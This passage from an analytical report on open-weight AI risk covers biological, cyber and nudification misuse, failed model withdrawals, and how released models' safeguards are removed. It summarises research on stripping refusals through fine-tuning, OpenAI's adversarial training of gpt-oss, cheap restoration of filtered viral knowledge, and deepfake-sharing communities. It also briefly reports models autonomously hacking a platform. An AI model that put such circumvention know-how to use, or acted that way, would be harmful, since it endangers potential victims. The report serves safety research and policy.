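In the other exercise, six biologists each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The exercise had only six pairs and produced only written plans, but it suggests that a model can supply specialist knowledge to a trained biologist.

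These findings concern models of different strengths, and not all are equally worrying. Anthropic, with some uncertainty, called the uplift from the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 "limited" for actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons. For its strongest models, the company now focuses on whether they could replace or speed up experts, as MCNAIR noted in a review of its decision on the later Claude Mythos 5.1.

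Anthropic hosts its models behind real-time blocking and access controls. The attack-planning exercise used a version with its safeguards removed, which is closer to what a misuser would have if a model of that strength were open-weight. In the *International AI Safety Report*'s November update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, downloadable models could by mid-2027 match the capabilities found in June 2026.

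### Could other tools supply the missing skill?

OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on a test in which GPT-5 improved a standard procedure for copying DNA over several rounds of laboratory experiments. This is evidence that models can help with laboratory work beyond reciting a protocol. But GPT-5 had a working experimental system and reliable results to learn from, and a beginner working alone may have neither.

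A misuser could have experiments done by an automated laboratory, where machines carry them out, or by a contract laboratory, where staff do so for a fee. This would considerably weaken the argument from tacit knowledge, because the laboratory would supply the skill. It would also involve another party, who could ask what the work is for. How well such laboratories would recognise a dangerous request is a separate question from how well a chatbot can teach. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the effect of AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work.

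Biological design tools raise a further concern. These models are trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, and can propose new sequences. In August, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that such models had helped compose complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The viruses do not infect people, but the result shows that a design on a computer can become a functioning organism, at least when a capable laboratory builds and tests it.

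Design tools and language models are thus most useful to people who already have laboratory skills. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that AI can amplify expertise without removing the need for it. The same article describes five cases that Anthropic reported in September, in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. The cases show that some of the people seeking such help have scientific training, but they do not establish bad intent, because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics.

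### Cyberattack has no materials stage

A cyberattacker needs no pathogen, laboratory or physical release. A model can output working code, which is much closer to the harm than a laboratory protocol is. But code rarely does damage unless the attacker has access to a particular system, for example through a stolen password or an unpatched flaw. Many attacks also need persistence, which means keeping that access after the owner restarts machines or changes passwords.

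Criminals who want money must then cash out, for example by demanding a ransom, selling stolen data or moving funds through accounts that the police cannot easily trace. A model can draft the ransom note, but victims may refuse to pay and banks may freeze a transfer. A phishing message, however well written, works only if somebody believes it. A saboteur who only wants to shut a system down can skip the financial stage.

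Unlike in biology, most of the remaining steps in cyber misuse are digital, so software can attempt them, check the result and try again thousands of times. In July, OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, The Irish Times reported. Tests of AI in cyberattacks tend to concentrate on the technical steps. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, for example, gave 157 participants tasks in network operations and in finding and exploiting software flaws. Someone skilled at these tasks still has more to do before committing a profitable crime, but less than someone with a good laboratory plan has to do before causing an epidemic.

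### How much of nudification's ease comes from the missing steps?

Before 2022, people could already use photo-editing software to make a finished abusive image that required no later steps, but doing so took skill and time. The lack of later steps therefore cannot by itself explain why nudification is now easy. Generative models made producing the image easy, and operators removed the need to install the models, so the user had nothing difficult left to do.

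But the later steps probably account for most of the difference between nudification and biological weapons. Hong and colleagues gave beginners a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and models that beat most virologists on written troubleshooting questions. About 19 in 20 still did not complete the core sequence, even though they did not have to acquire anything in secret, scale up production or release an agent.

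Forecasters also seem to expect risk to rise less than beginners' success rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, forecasters would infer that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak had only doubled. A doubling would still be very serious, and nobody can yet check their judgment against data.

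The physical steps leave places to intervene after a model's weights are public. One is the sale of synthetic DNA, for which the United States has introduced new ordering rules, according to Homeland Security News Wire. These steps offer the least protection against people with laboratory training and a place to work, who have already passed several of the stages that defeat a beginner and are also the most likely to notice when a model's advice is wrong.

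## Can a released model be withdrawn?

Interventions after a model's release matter more if nobody can undo the release. Nudification offers direct evidence on whether anyone can, because developers and platforms have tried several times to withdraw image models that people were using for sexual abuse. They could stop new downloads, but they could not delete copies that people had already saved.

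### Three attempts

DeepNude ran on the customer's own computer. Its makers had sold it for a few months before press coverage made it notorious on 26 June 2019, and they withdrew it within days. "The probability that people will misuse it is too high," they wrote, according to BBC News' *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. They also predicted that some copies would spread anyway, according to The News Minute's *DeepNude app, which created fake nude pics of women, pulled down*.

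The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) reports that the makers closed their website, stopped activating new installations and shut off the online storage from which each installation fetched its trained model. But the model was only 2.1 gigabytes, and the copies people shared already contained it. Hundreds of people were soon passing around pirated versions of the $50 edition. Some contained malware, while others worked better than the original because programmers had fixed its bugs. The programmers had also removed the watermark that labelled the pictures as fake. One chat server where people sought the software had more than 20,000 members.

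On 11 July, about two weeks after the withdrawal, a bot offering the same service opened on the messaging app Telegram. By July 2020 its users had targeted at least 100,000 women, according to research by the security company Sensity described in MIT Technology Review's *A deepfake bot is being used to “undress” underage girls* (2020). The bot was free and needed no installation, so it was easier to use than DeepNude. Given the timing, its operators probably used DeepNude's software or something derived from it, but MIT Technology Review reported only that the technology was "very similar". They could also have built the bot independently, because DeepNude was based on published university research.

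Far more people used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator Runway created with funding from Stability AI. Its training data included child sexual abuse material. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, days after a researcher asked the company why it was still available. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

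IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported more than 6 million downloads of the model from Hugging Face in the month before its removal. The number of people who downloaded it was probably much smaller, because one automated system can fetch the same file many times. After that, the model remained available elsewhere, as did hundreds of versions derived from it.

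LAION, the non-profit organisation that compiled the index of images, took it offline in December 2023 and released a cleaned version eight months later. This did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old version, so David Thiel, the Stanford researcher who exposed the problem, called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn as well.

The largest removal came in 2025. In May, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that reproduced real people, and it went on to delete at least 50,000 of them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, had found 33,804 such adapters among 221,304 files on the site. Civitai announced the ban in advance, and users saved copies in the short time before deletion.

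In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face under uninformative names. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that a few accounts had uploaded much of the material. When Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed, the company removed some but left others online, and it did not ban the accounts.

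### What removal changed

Copies survived all three withdrawals, but their number is harder to establish. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) identified 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for uses that major platforms prohibit or restrict, about three-quarters of them sexual. They found 8,318 of these through one archive, including 997 (12%) that the original platform had removed but people could still download. Many of these models depict fictional characters, so the 12% figure describes harmful image models in general, not nudification alone.

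*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected links that people posted over 41 days in early 2026 on a forum for requesting and trading nudified images. Members shared almost all the models for making sexual content through a single archive. The original platforms had deleted 63% of the distinct models shared through that archive.

Neither percentage measures the share of deleted models that survive, because both samples contain only models that someone could still find. Calculating that share would require starting with a list of deleted models. The reporter at 404 Media came closest, using the Zurich researchers' list to trace copies. If the two counts cover the same models, about a tenth were on Hugging Face two months after the ban. That is a minimum for survival, since other copies may have been on other sites or on people's own computers.

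The ban made the models harder to find. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name no longer turned up the re-uploaded files, so users had to know about a separate index. This probably put off some casual users, though the forum evidence suggests that committed ones soon learned where to look. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of downloads before and after the ban, which would be the most useful measurement for nudification because casual users account for most of the demand.

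Stricter rules also had little immediate effect on new uploads. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, a few weeks before it banned models of real people. Wang and colleagues counted 451 new harmful models on the site in April and 446 in May. Nearly four-fifths of the archive's April additions were dated the 24th, the day after the rules changed. The researchers suggest that the rules may have contributed to this migration. People may have copied models in bulk because they expected deletions.

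Surviving copies still have to be hosted somewhere, which leaves platforms some control. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to just 424 accounts. They recommend that platforms share digital fingerprints of deleted models to stop a file removed from one site from reappearing on another, though this would catch only exact copies. Cui and colleagues instead urge platforms to concentrate on keeping harmful models from being published. A platform could do both, but there is no good evidence yet on how much either would reduce abuse.

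Losing the developer's support made the least difference. Strangers repaired DeepNude after its makers abandoned it, and Runway said it had already stopped maintaining Stable Diffusion 1.5. A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, so it does not deteriorate when its developer stops working on it. In the Grok episode, by contrast, xAI controlled the only copy the public could use and changed its behaviour within weeks.

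### How quickly would a developer have to act?

Withdrawing a model is most likely to work while few people have a copy. Suppose each person who downloads it has a 0.5% chance of later republishing it (an invented figure). Using the formula from the earlier section on numbers, the chance that at least one of them republishes it is 4.9% with ten downloaders, 39% with a hundred, and 99.3% with a thousand. Removing the model after a thousand downloads would therefore almost certainly fail to eliminate it.

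The calculation treats the downloaders' decisions as independent and the 0.5% as constant, but a deletion can change people's behaviour. Civitai's users organised to save models because the company had announced that it would delete them. A developer who removes a model without warning gives people less time to make copies, but also cuts off legitimate users, who may depend on it.

People can copy a released model within hours, before its developer withdraws it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, which they described as one of the most powerful open language models at the time. They deleted it the same day because they had missed a required test for toxic output, but several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again, 404 Media reported. There was no sign that the model was especially dangerous, but its reputation gave people a reason to keep it.

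GPT-4chan is the best counter-example. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber, trained this language model on posts from an anonymous message board, and it produced racist and other abusive text. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled it, according to The Gradient. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reported that more than 1,000 users had downloaded it by then. That is far fewer than the monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and no market comparable to the one for nudification seems to have developed around GPT-4chan.

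Quick action by the platform probably helped keep the number low. But demand may explain more of the difference, since anyone can write a hateful post without a special model. The case also concerned offensive text, which is very different from a pathogen or a working cyberattack. For a biological model, the number of people with a copy would matter less than whether one of them was a trained microbiologist with bad intentions.

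Developers also need time to discover that they have made a mistake. Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech-generating system, on 25 August 2025 and removed its code on 5 September because people had misused it, according to Microsoft (2025). Eleven days is a fast response to misuse, but WizardLM 2 was online for far less time. With biology, a developer might see no misuse before a serious attack, and so would have to rely on tests to discover the mistake.

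How much a quick withdrawal achieves depends on when people download the model, and there is little evidence on this. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) presents curves in which downloads rise sharply at launch and then level off. However, the researchers acknowledge that the curves fit the data poorly, and their download data began only in September 2024, so they lacked the first weeks for older models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses better records, with weekly Hugging Face figures going back to June 2020, drawn from internal data that exclude duplicate downloads. Similar data by the hour or day could show how many copies exist before a developer can realistically react.

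People were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 millions of times a month almost two years after its release. A late withdrawal can therefore prevent many downloads, mostly by people who would take whatever is easiest to get. That is useful for reducing the number of nudification victims, but it offers much less protection against a determined group that needs only one copy.

### Larger models are harder to run

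Copying a file works the same way whether it contains an image generator or a model that can help with virology. The main practical difference is size. Cui and colleagues report that a common image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some ordinary gaming computers have. An open video model needs 24 gigabytes, which they consider out of reach for many users.

The largest language models need much more storage and memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, nearly 500 times as much as DeepNude's model. It still fits on a cheap external drive. Running it means holding most of its parameters in fast memory, which would take about 42 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. People can reduce this by compressing the model, which usually lowers its quality, or they can rent computers by the hour.

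Fewer people could run a powerful language model privately than can run an image generator. The rest would depend on a company to run it, as many people already do with image models. Wang and colleagues found that two commercial services offered 3,930 of the harmful models without requiring customers to download anything. If such companies dropped a very large model, most people would lose access to it. Withdrawal might then achieve more than it did with DeepNude, even though the files would still exist.

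The cost of hardware does least to stop the misusers of most concern in biology. Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded the hardware, and so could any state. The barrier also tends to fall over time, as hardware improves and developers fit more ability into smaller models. It is better seen as a delay, whose length depends on how much the misuser can spend.

### How quickly do old capabilities lose their value?

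A surviving copy matters only while it remains useful, and old image models remain useful for a long time. The Stable Diffusion family, whose first version dates from 2022, produced about 42% of the fully synthetic images that Cui and colleagues could trace to a model in early 2026. That share includes SDXL, a newer version that Runway's removal did not affect. Wang and colleagues found that about 22% of the harmful models with a known base derived from the first two generations of Stable Diffusion. Many of these models predate the August 2024 removal, so the figure does not show whether the removal slowed new work.

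An abuser needs a picture that looks real enough to humiliate someone, and a model that could make one in 2023 still can. Victims cannot install an update to protect their photographs. But newer models displace older ones when they offer something the older ones lack. In the same forum data, Wan, a family of open video models, accounted for about two-thirds of the videos.

Cyber capabilities may lose value faster. Software companies fix the flaws they learn about, and defenders with newer models can search for the rest before attackers find them. A model that was alarming at its release might find little to exploit in well-maintained systems a few years later. But many organisations install fixes late or never, and an old model that can analyse code in general could still be used on new software. The ability to deceive people may hardly lose value at all, since a convincing phishing message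 from an old model is still convincing. No one seems to have measured how quickly an unchanged model becomes less useful to attackers, so any specific rate would be unreliable.

The properties of a known pathogen and the techniques for growing it change little over a decade, so sound advice from a model saved in 2026 would probably still be sound in 2036. A saved copy also keeps its errors. The 2025 models in the laboratory trial gave beginners poor advice on assembling DNA, and an open-weight model with the same weakness would keep giving poor advice unless someone trained it further. Better screening of DNA orders, faster vaccine development and closer monitoring of disease could make a model's advice less dangerous, but they take years to build, and the model would be available in the meantime.

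The danger of an old copy also depends on what else is available. If several equally capable models are public, withdrawing one changes little because a misuser can choose another. The release that matters most is therefore the first to give the public a dangerous ability, since it adds the most risk and nobody can reverse it. A later developer can justifiably argue that its own release adds almost no risk only if the earlier model is as good at the dangerous task, and the developer would have to test both models on that task to find out.

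## How well do safeguards survive once a model is released?

A developer who cannot withdraw a model has to rely on the safeguards in place at release. The history of nudification suggests that people soon remove them. But "removing safeguards" can mean three different acts, some much harder than others.

### Filters, refusals and missing knowledge

The easiest safeguard to disable is an external filter, which works outside the model. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer also controls the filter, so Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable.

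Undoing trained refusals takes slightly more work. The developer has trained the model to decline certain requests, but the model is still able to carry them out. A little further training makes it comply again, and most people don't even need to do that, because others have already published thousands of altered text models.

If the developer kept a subject out of the training data, removing the model's safeguards does not give it knowledge of that subject. The misuser must instead find good material on the subject, train the model on it and work out whether the model has learned it.

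| | Switching off a filter | Undoing trained refusals | Teaching a missing capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the safeguard did | Blocked requests or outputs from outside the model | Made the model decline to use an ability it had | Kept the model from learning the ability |
| Data needed | None | Few examples | Many good examples of the subject |
| Skill needed | Enough to run the model | Some experience of training, or none if someone shares an altered copy | Experience of training, and enough knowledge of the subject to choose and check the data |
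| Computing needed | None beyond running the model | Little | More, though often still affordable |

Some developers try to remove a dangerous ability after training, a technique called unlearning, but in practice the result is more like a refusal. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning, probably because such training mostly hides an ability and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Results vary, however. Kamachee and colleagues describe a method that let image models withstand up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit material, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.

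### Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2

Two image generators that appeared in 2022 had very different safeguards. OpenAI said it had filtered explicit images out of DALL-E 2's training data. It also blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, checked the generated images, required users to register and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some explicit images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

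Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1.x on weakly filtered images that included a substantial amount of explicit material, then released it with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit output. Nobody can enforce a licence on a stranger's home computer, and users switched off the filter, so misuse required only the easiest of the three acts. Fine-tuning the model on a particular person's face then took little more work, because it could already draw faces and naked bodies.

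This comparison cannot show which of OpenAI's measures mattered most, because OpenAI both filtered DALL-E 2's training data and monitored its use. A better test came in November 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 with open weights but filtered adult content out of the training data. Users who wanted explicit images complained that the model was useless for making them. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for explicit images, they found at least 179,345 results for the 1.x models and 128 for the 2.x models. They also found 37,075 explicit models derived from 1.x and 186 derived from 2.x.

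These figures probably overstate the effect of filtering, because far fewer people used the later version at all. The unfiltered 1.x family had about 0.49 explicit derived models for every non-explicit one, and the filtered 2.x family had 0.20. Combined with the earlier figures, these ratios imply that 1.x also had roughly 80 times as many non-explicit derived models. Relative to non-explicit models, explicit ones were about two and a half times as common in 1.x. This adjusted figure may understate the effect, since some people abandoned 2.0 because of the filtering.

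Filtering therefore seems to have made one model much less attractive to abusers, but it helped victims less, because anyone who disliked version 2.0 could keep using the earlier version.

### The same pattern in video

The same thing happened with open-weight video generators in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for ten popular model families on general forums and on forums for explicit AI content. Alibaba's Wan 2.x family accounted for 16% of results on the general forums and 40% on the explicit ones. Among models on Civitai and a site that archives its models, Wan 2.x accounted for 41% of non-explicit results and 62% of explicit ones.

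Search results are a rough measure of use, and much explicit video does not show real people without their consent. But Wan also accounted for most of the videos in the forum data described earlier, which came from people trading nudified images.

Alibaba reported that it had scored all of Wan 2.1's training data for explicit content and filtered out what was inappropriate. It gave no further details and did not answer questions from Kamachee and colleagues. The filter may have let too much through, or users may have trained the model on explicit content afterward. Outsiders cannot tell which, so a developer's unsupported statement that it filtered the data is weak evidence that a model is safe.

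Four of the ten developers mentioned filtering, each in less than a paragraph. Only the developer of Cosmos described safeguards added after training, and none mentioned a staged release. No developer reported testing what its model could do after someone had fine-tuned it for harm, although such altered versions account for much of the abuse. Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language reports, so they may have missed some disclosures.

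### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran this missing test on its language model gpt-oss before releasing it with open weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers tried to make the larger of the model's two versions as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

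Researchers imagined an attacker who could not build the released model from scratch but had technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero while maintaining its scores on difficult science questions.

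The researchers then tried to make the model more capable in biology by training it on specialist material and on using a web browser. In one test of open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the approximate expert score of 20%. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data specifically for that skill.

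The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's own biology tests and worse on the others. In outside tests with SecureBio it performed about as well as o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It was generally the most capable of the four, but on most tests another open model came close. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was publicly available.

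Cybersecurity training achieved less. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. Without hints, every model failed every task in simulated computer networks. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training could not raise its scores by removing refusals. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

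This is good evidence that refusals offer almost no protection against a capable attacker. The evidence that new abilities are hard to add is weaker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete, and they did not try adding back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what was already available and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

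The conclusion also depends on when it was drawn. A model that adds little to what was public in August 2025 could still be unsafe, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could carry open models to a dangerous level. Attackers can unlock more in stronger models, so for biology it is important to know whether a developer can leave the dangerous knowledge out.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of language models

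For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the training data from several biology-related sources, which still left a great deal to learn from. The model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, and found no substantial effect.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch with the same design but different training text. They used a list of terms to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

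The filtered models scored no better than chance on one test of threat-related knowledge and showed no measurable loss in other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

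Reversing the safeguard did not take much computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that it would now cost less than $100, assuming a suitable dataset is available.

O'Brien and colleagues used text that covered only fairly harmless topics related to the dangerous ones, and it came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They suggest that good data will be the main obstacle, and that hazardous data may be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much effort that would take, or how well a model would learn from a cheaper, poorer collection.

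The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what a weapon-maker needs. The experiment shows that filtering can leave a lasting gap in what a model knows, but not how lasting the gap would be in a model with a hundred times as many parameters.

### Genome and protein models

Some developers have applied the same safeguard to models that learn from biological sequences. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants. Several teams have since tried to restore the missing knowledge.

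In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect people, with mixed results. They tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies, although that virus was not in its training data. The model scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A specialised tool scored 0.8, so it would have served an attacker better.

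Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that retraining could restore some of Evo 2's ability to handle viruses its developers had filtered out, depending on how closely a virus was related to those in the retraining data. Less than an hour of retraining on a single high-end chip enabled Evo 2 to handle a species missing from the retraining data if the data included its close relatives. For more distant relatives, much longer training brought a modest improvement in one case and none in another. In a separate test of predicting the effects of mutations, about 29 hours of chip time raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

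Neither team had an unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so they could not tell how much ability filtering had removed. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, solved this problem by training pairs of protein models, one with viral data and one without, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

Filtering worked better on larger models. In predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones, but on other proteins they improved almost as much. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses, so the average is a poor guide to how well filtering would work for any particular virus.

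Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all the lost performance, for less than $80 in computing even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding data, because most viral sequences are already public. They trained only one model of each kind, and their tests measured how well the models made predictions about proteins. Nobody has yet worked out how such scores translate into an ability to cause harm.

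The computing costs for the language and protein models are similar and trivial. The main difference is that public databases already hold most of the sequences a protein model lacks, whereas somebody would have to collect and check the text a language model lacks.

### Why sexual images are easier to restore

Whether a misuser can fill a gap in a model's knowledge depends largely on how easily they can find good training examples and tell whether the training worked.

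| What someone wants to teach the model | Examples to train on | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | Abundant | By eye, in seconds |
| Hazardous laboratory advice | Scarce, and hard for a non-expert to select | By laboratory work, often over weeks |
| Predictions about viral sequences | Mostly public | Partly against published measurements, otherwise in a laboratory |
| Hacking | Abundant | Automatically, on a test system |

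Training a released model to make sexual images is relatively easy because the web is full of examples and anyone can see whether a picture looks real. If one attempt fails, someone can adjust the training and try again the same evening.

Someone trying to restore laboratory knowledge has no such quick check, since a beginner may not notice a wrong answer. Test scores are not a safe substitute. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest of four answers gave 46% accuracy, so they removed questions that a model could answer by such tricks. They also trained some models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This often raised the models' scores on threat-related questions, perhaps because it taught them to spot patterns in the tests. An attacker who saw scores rise in this way might wrongly conclude that the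 model had learned something useful.

O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to use toxic language. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents can remove the facts. A model can pick up a tendency to be offensive from almost any part of its training data, which would explain why other researchers found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. The ability to make sexual images doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a model trained without explicit pictures lacks some visual knowledge but has still learned to depict bodies, skin and light.

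### Supplying the knowledge at the time of use

A misuser can sometimes avoid retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the models used it well. Someone with the right papers could do the same, or connect the model to a search engine. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material, prevented this when the researchers used it alone. None of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

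O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little here, because a person who can search for the information can also read it. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a beginner with fifty technical papers, who may need help understanding them and deciding which ones apply. That beginner is still worse off with a filtered model than with an unfiltered one, because they must know what to look for.

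The scarcity of data and skill may not last either. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to produce some of their training material on faulty protocols, so a capable model can help supply the data another model lacks. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AI agents can do the engineering work of retraining, the remaining barrier is mostly its cost. The argument is sound but incomplete, because an agent that can run the training still needs good data and a way to check the result.

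Cyber misuse is closer to nudification in both respects. Code and written accounts of past attacks are plentiful, and a program can test whether an exploit works. OpenAI still gained very little when it tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking, though these conditions should have made that easy. The training probably did not address the model's main problem, poor performance on long tasks of any kind. Developers are working hard to fix that weakness for commercial reasons, so attackers may not need to.

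Filtering is also a less promising safeguard against cyber misuse. A model uses the same knowledge to find a flaw, whether to exploit it or to repair it. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether developers can remove the ability to exploit flaws and keep the ability to repair them. Few companies will want to remove coding skill, because it is a large part of what customers pay for.

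### How much of the lesson carries over

Users soon remove external filters and trained refusals from released models, whatever the models' subject. They have defeated both in image and text models, and OpenAI removed the refusals from its own model without damaging it. Anyone deciding whether to release a model with biological or cyber abilities should therefore judge it as if it had neither safeguard.

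Safeguards may be harder to undo after release when the developer has kept the relevant knowledge out of the model, but this depends on the subject. Others can cheaply add what is missing if it concerns sexual images or viral sequences. Hazardous laboratory knowledge may take much longer to add because data are scarce and mistakes are hard to see, though the evidence comes from small models and harmless substitutes for that knowledge. Developers have not yet shown that they can keep hacking ability out of a model without making it worse at ordinary programming.

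## Would hobbyists build communities around dangerous capabilities?

People who want to add a missing ability to an image generator seldom do all the work themselves. One hobbyist makes an adapter, another writes instructions, and strangers use both, often for free. If similar groups formed around pathogens or hacking, each misuser would have much less to work out alone.

### How the image communities work

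Cui and colleagues collected their forum data from one such group, on the anonymous site 4chan. Over 41 days they identified 24,105 sexual images and videos of real people that users had made with AI. Of these, 55.8% targeted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of the gap arises because earlier studies covered marketplaces and model-sharing platforms, where producers choose the subjects and mostly prefer famous ones. On 4chan, users request the person they want, and three-quarters of the 16,876 requests were for non-celebrities.

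A requester usually posts an ordinary photograph and describes the image they want. Someone with the right hardware and knowledge may then make that image and post it in the same discussion. Cui and colleagues used face-matching software to look for these replies and found one for 22.6% of requests. The true share is probably higher, because the software misses unclear faces.

They argue that a small core of producers keeps the group going. They counted 61 people who posted under a name and contributed at least five items each, together making about a fifth of the total. The most prolific made 780. Nearly everyone else posted anonymously, so we don't know whether the other four-fifths came from thousands of occasional producers or a few dozen busy ones. The core's effect on demand is better evidence of its importance. Its members started the five discussions with the most requests, and requests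 peaked when the most prolific producer opened a new discussion.

These producers gain a reputation, and some use their free images to attract paying customers elsewhere. Some accept only certain kinds of target, or favour requesters who give the woman's name and say how they know her, which exposes her further and makes the requester more complicit. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) reports other motives for making such images, including curiosity, revenge and a wish to demean or silence victims.

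Money explains little of the sharing on model platforms. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai whose makers had tagged them as depicting a celebrity. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times by the end of 2024, before Civitai banned models of real people. Users tipped the makers roughly $1,500, or about four cents a model. Half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one such model, while one shared 975. Contributing takes little effort, since makers' descriptions and online tutorials suggest that training an adapter takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes.

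The communities also help newcomers start making images themselves. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from another part of 4chan between June and November 2025. Three-quarters of the requests for resources were for tools for making images. Only 62 of the 17,702 requests for a finished image (0.4%) received one in a direct reply. That figure isn't comparable with the 22.6% above, because Cui and colleagues looked for a matching face anywhere in the discussion and studied an area of the forum dedicated to requests.

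Posts that shared a resource were more likely to get a response than any other kind. About nine in ten reactions to shared adapters were positive, while 30% of reactions to links for commercial nudification services were negative. Members seem to admire people who make images with their own tools and look down on those who pay a website.

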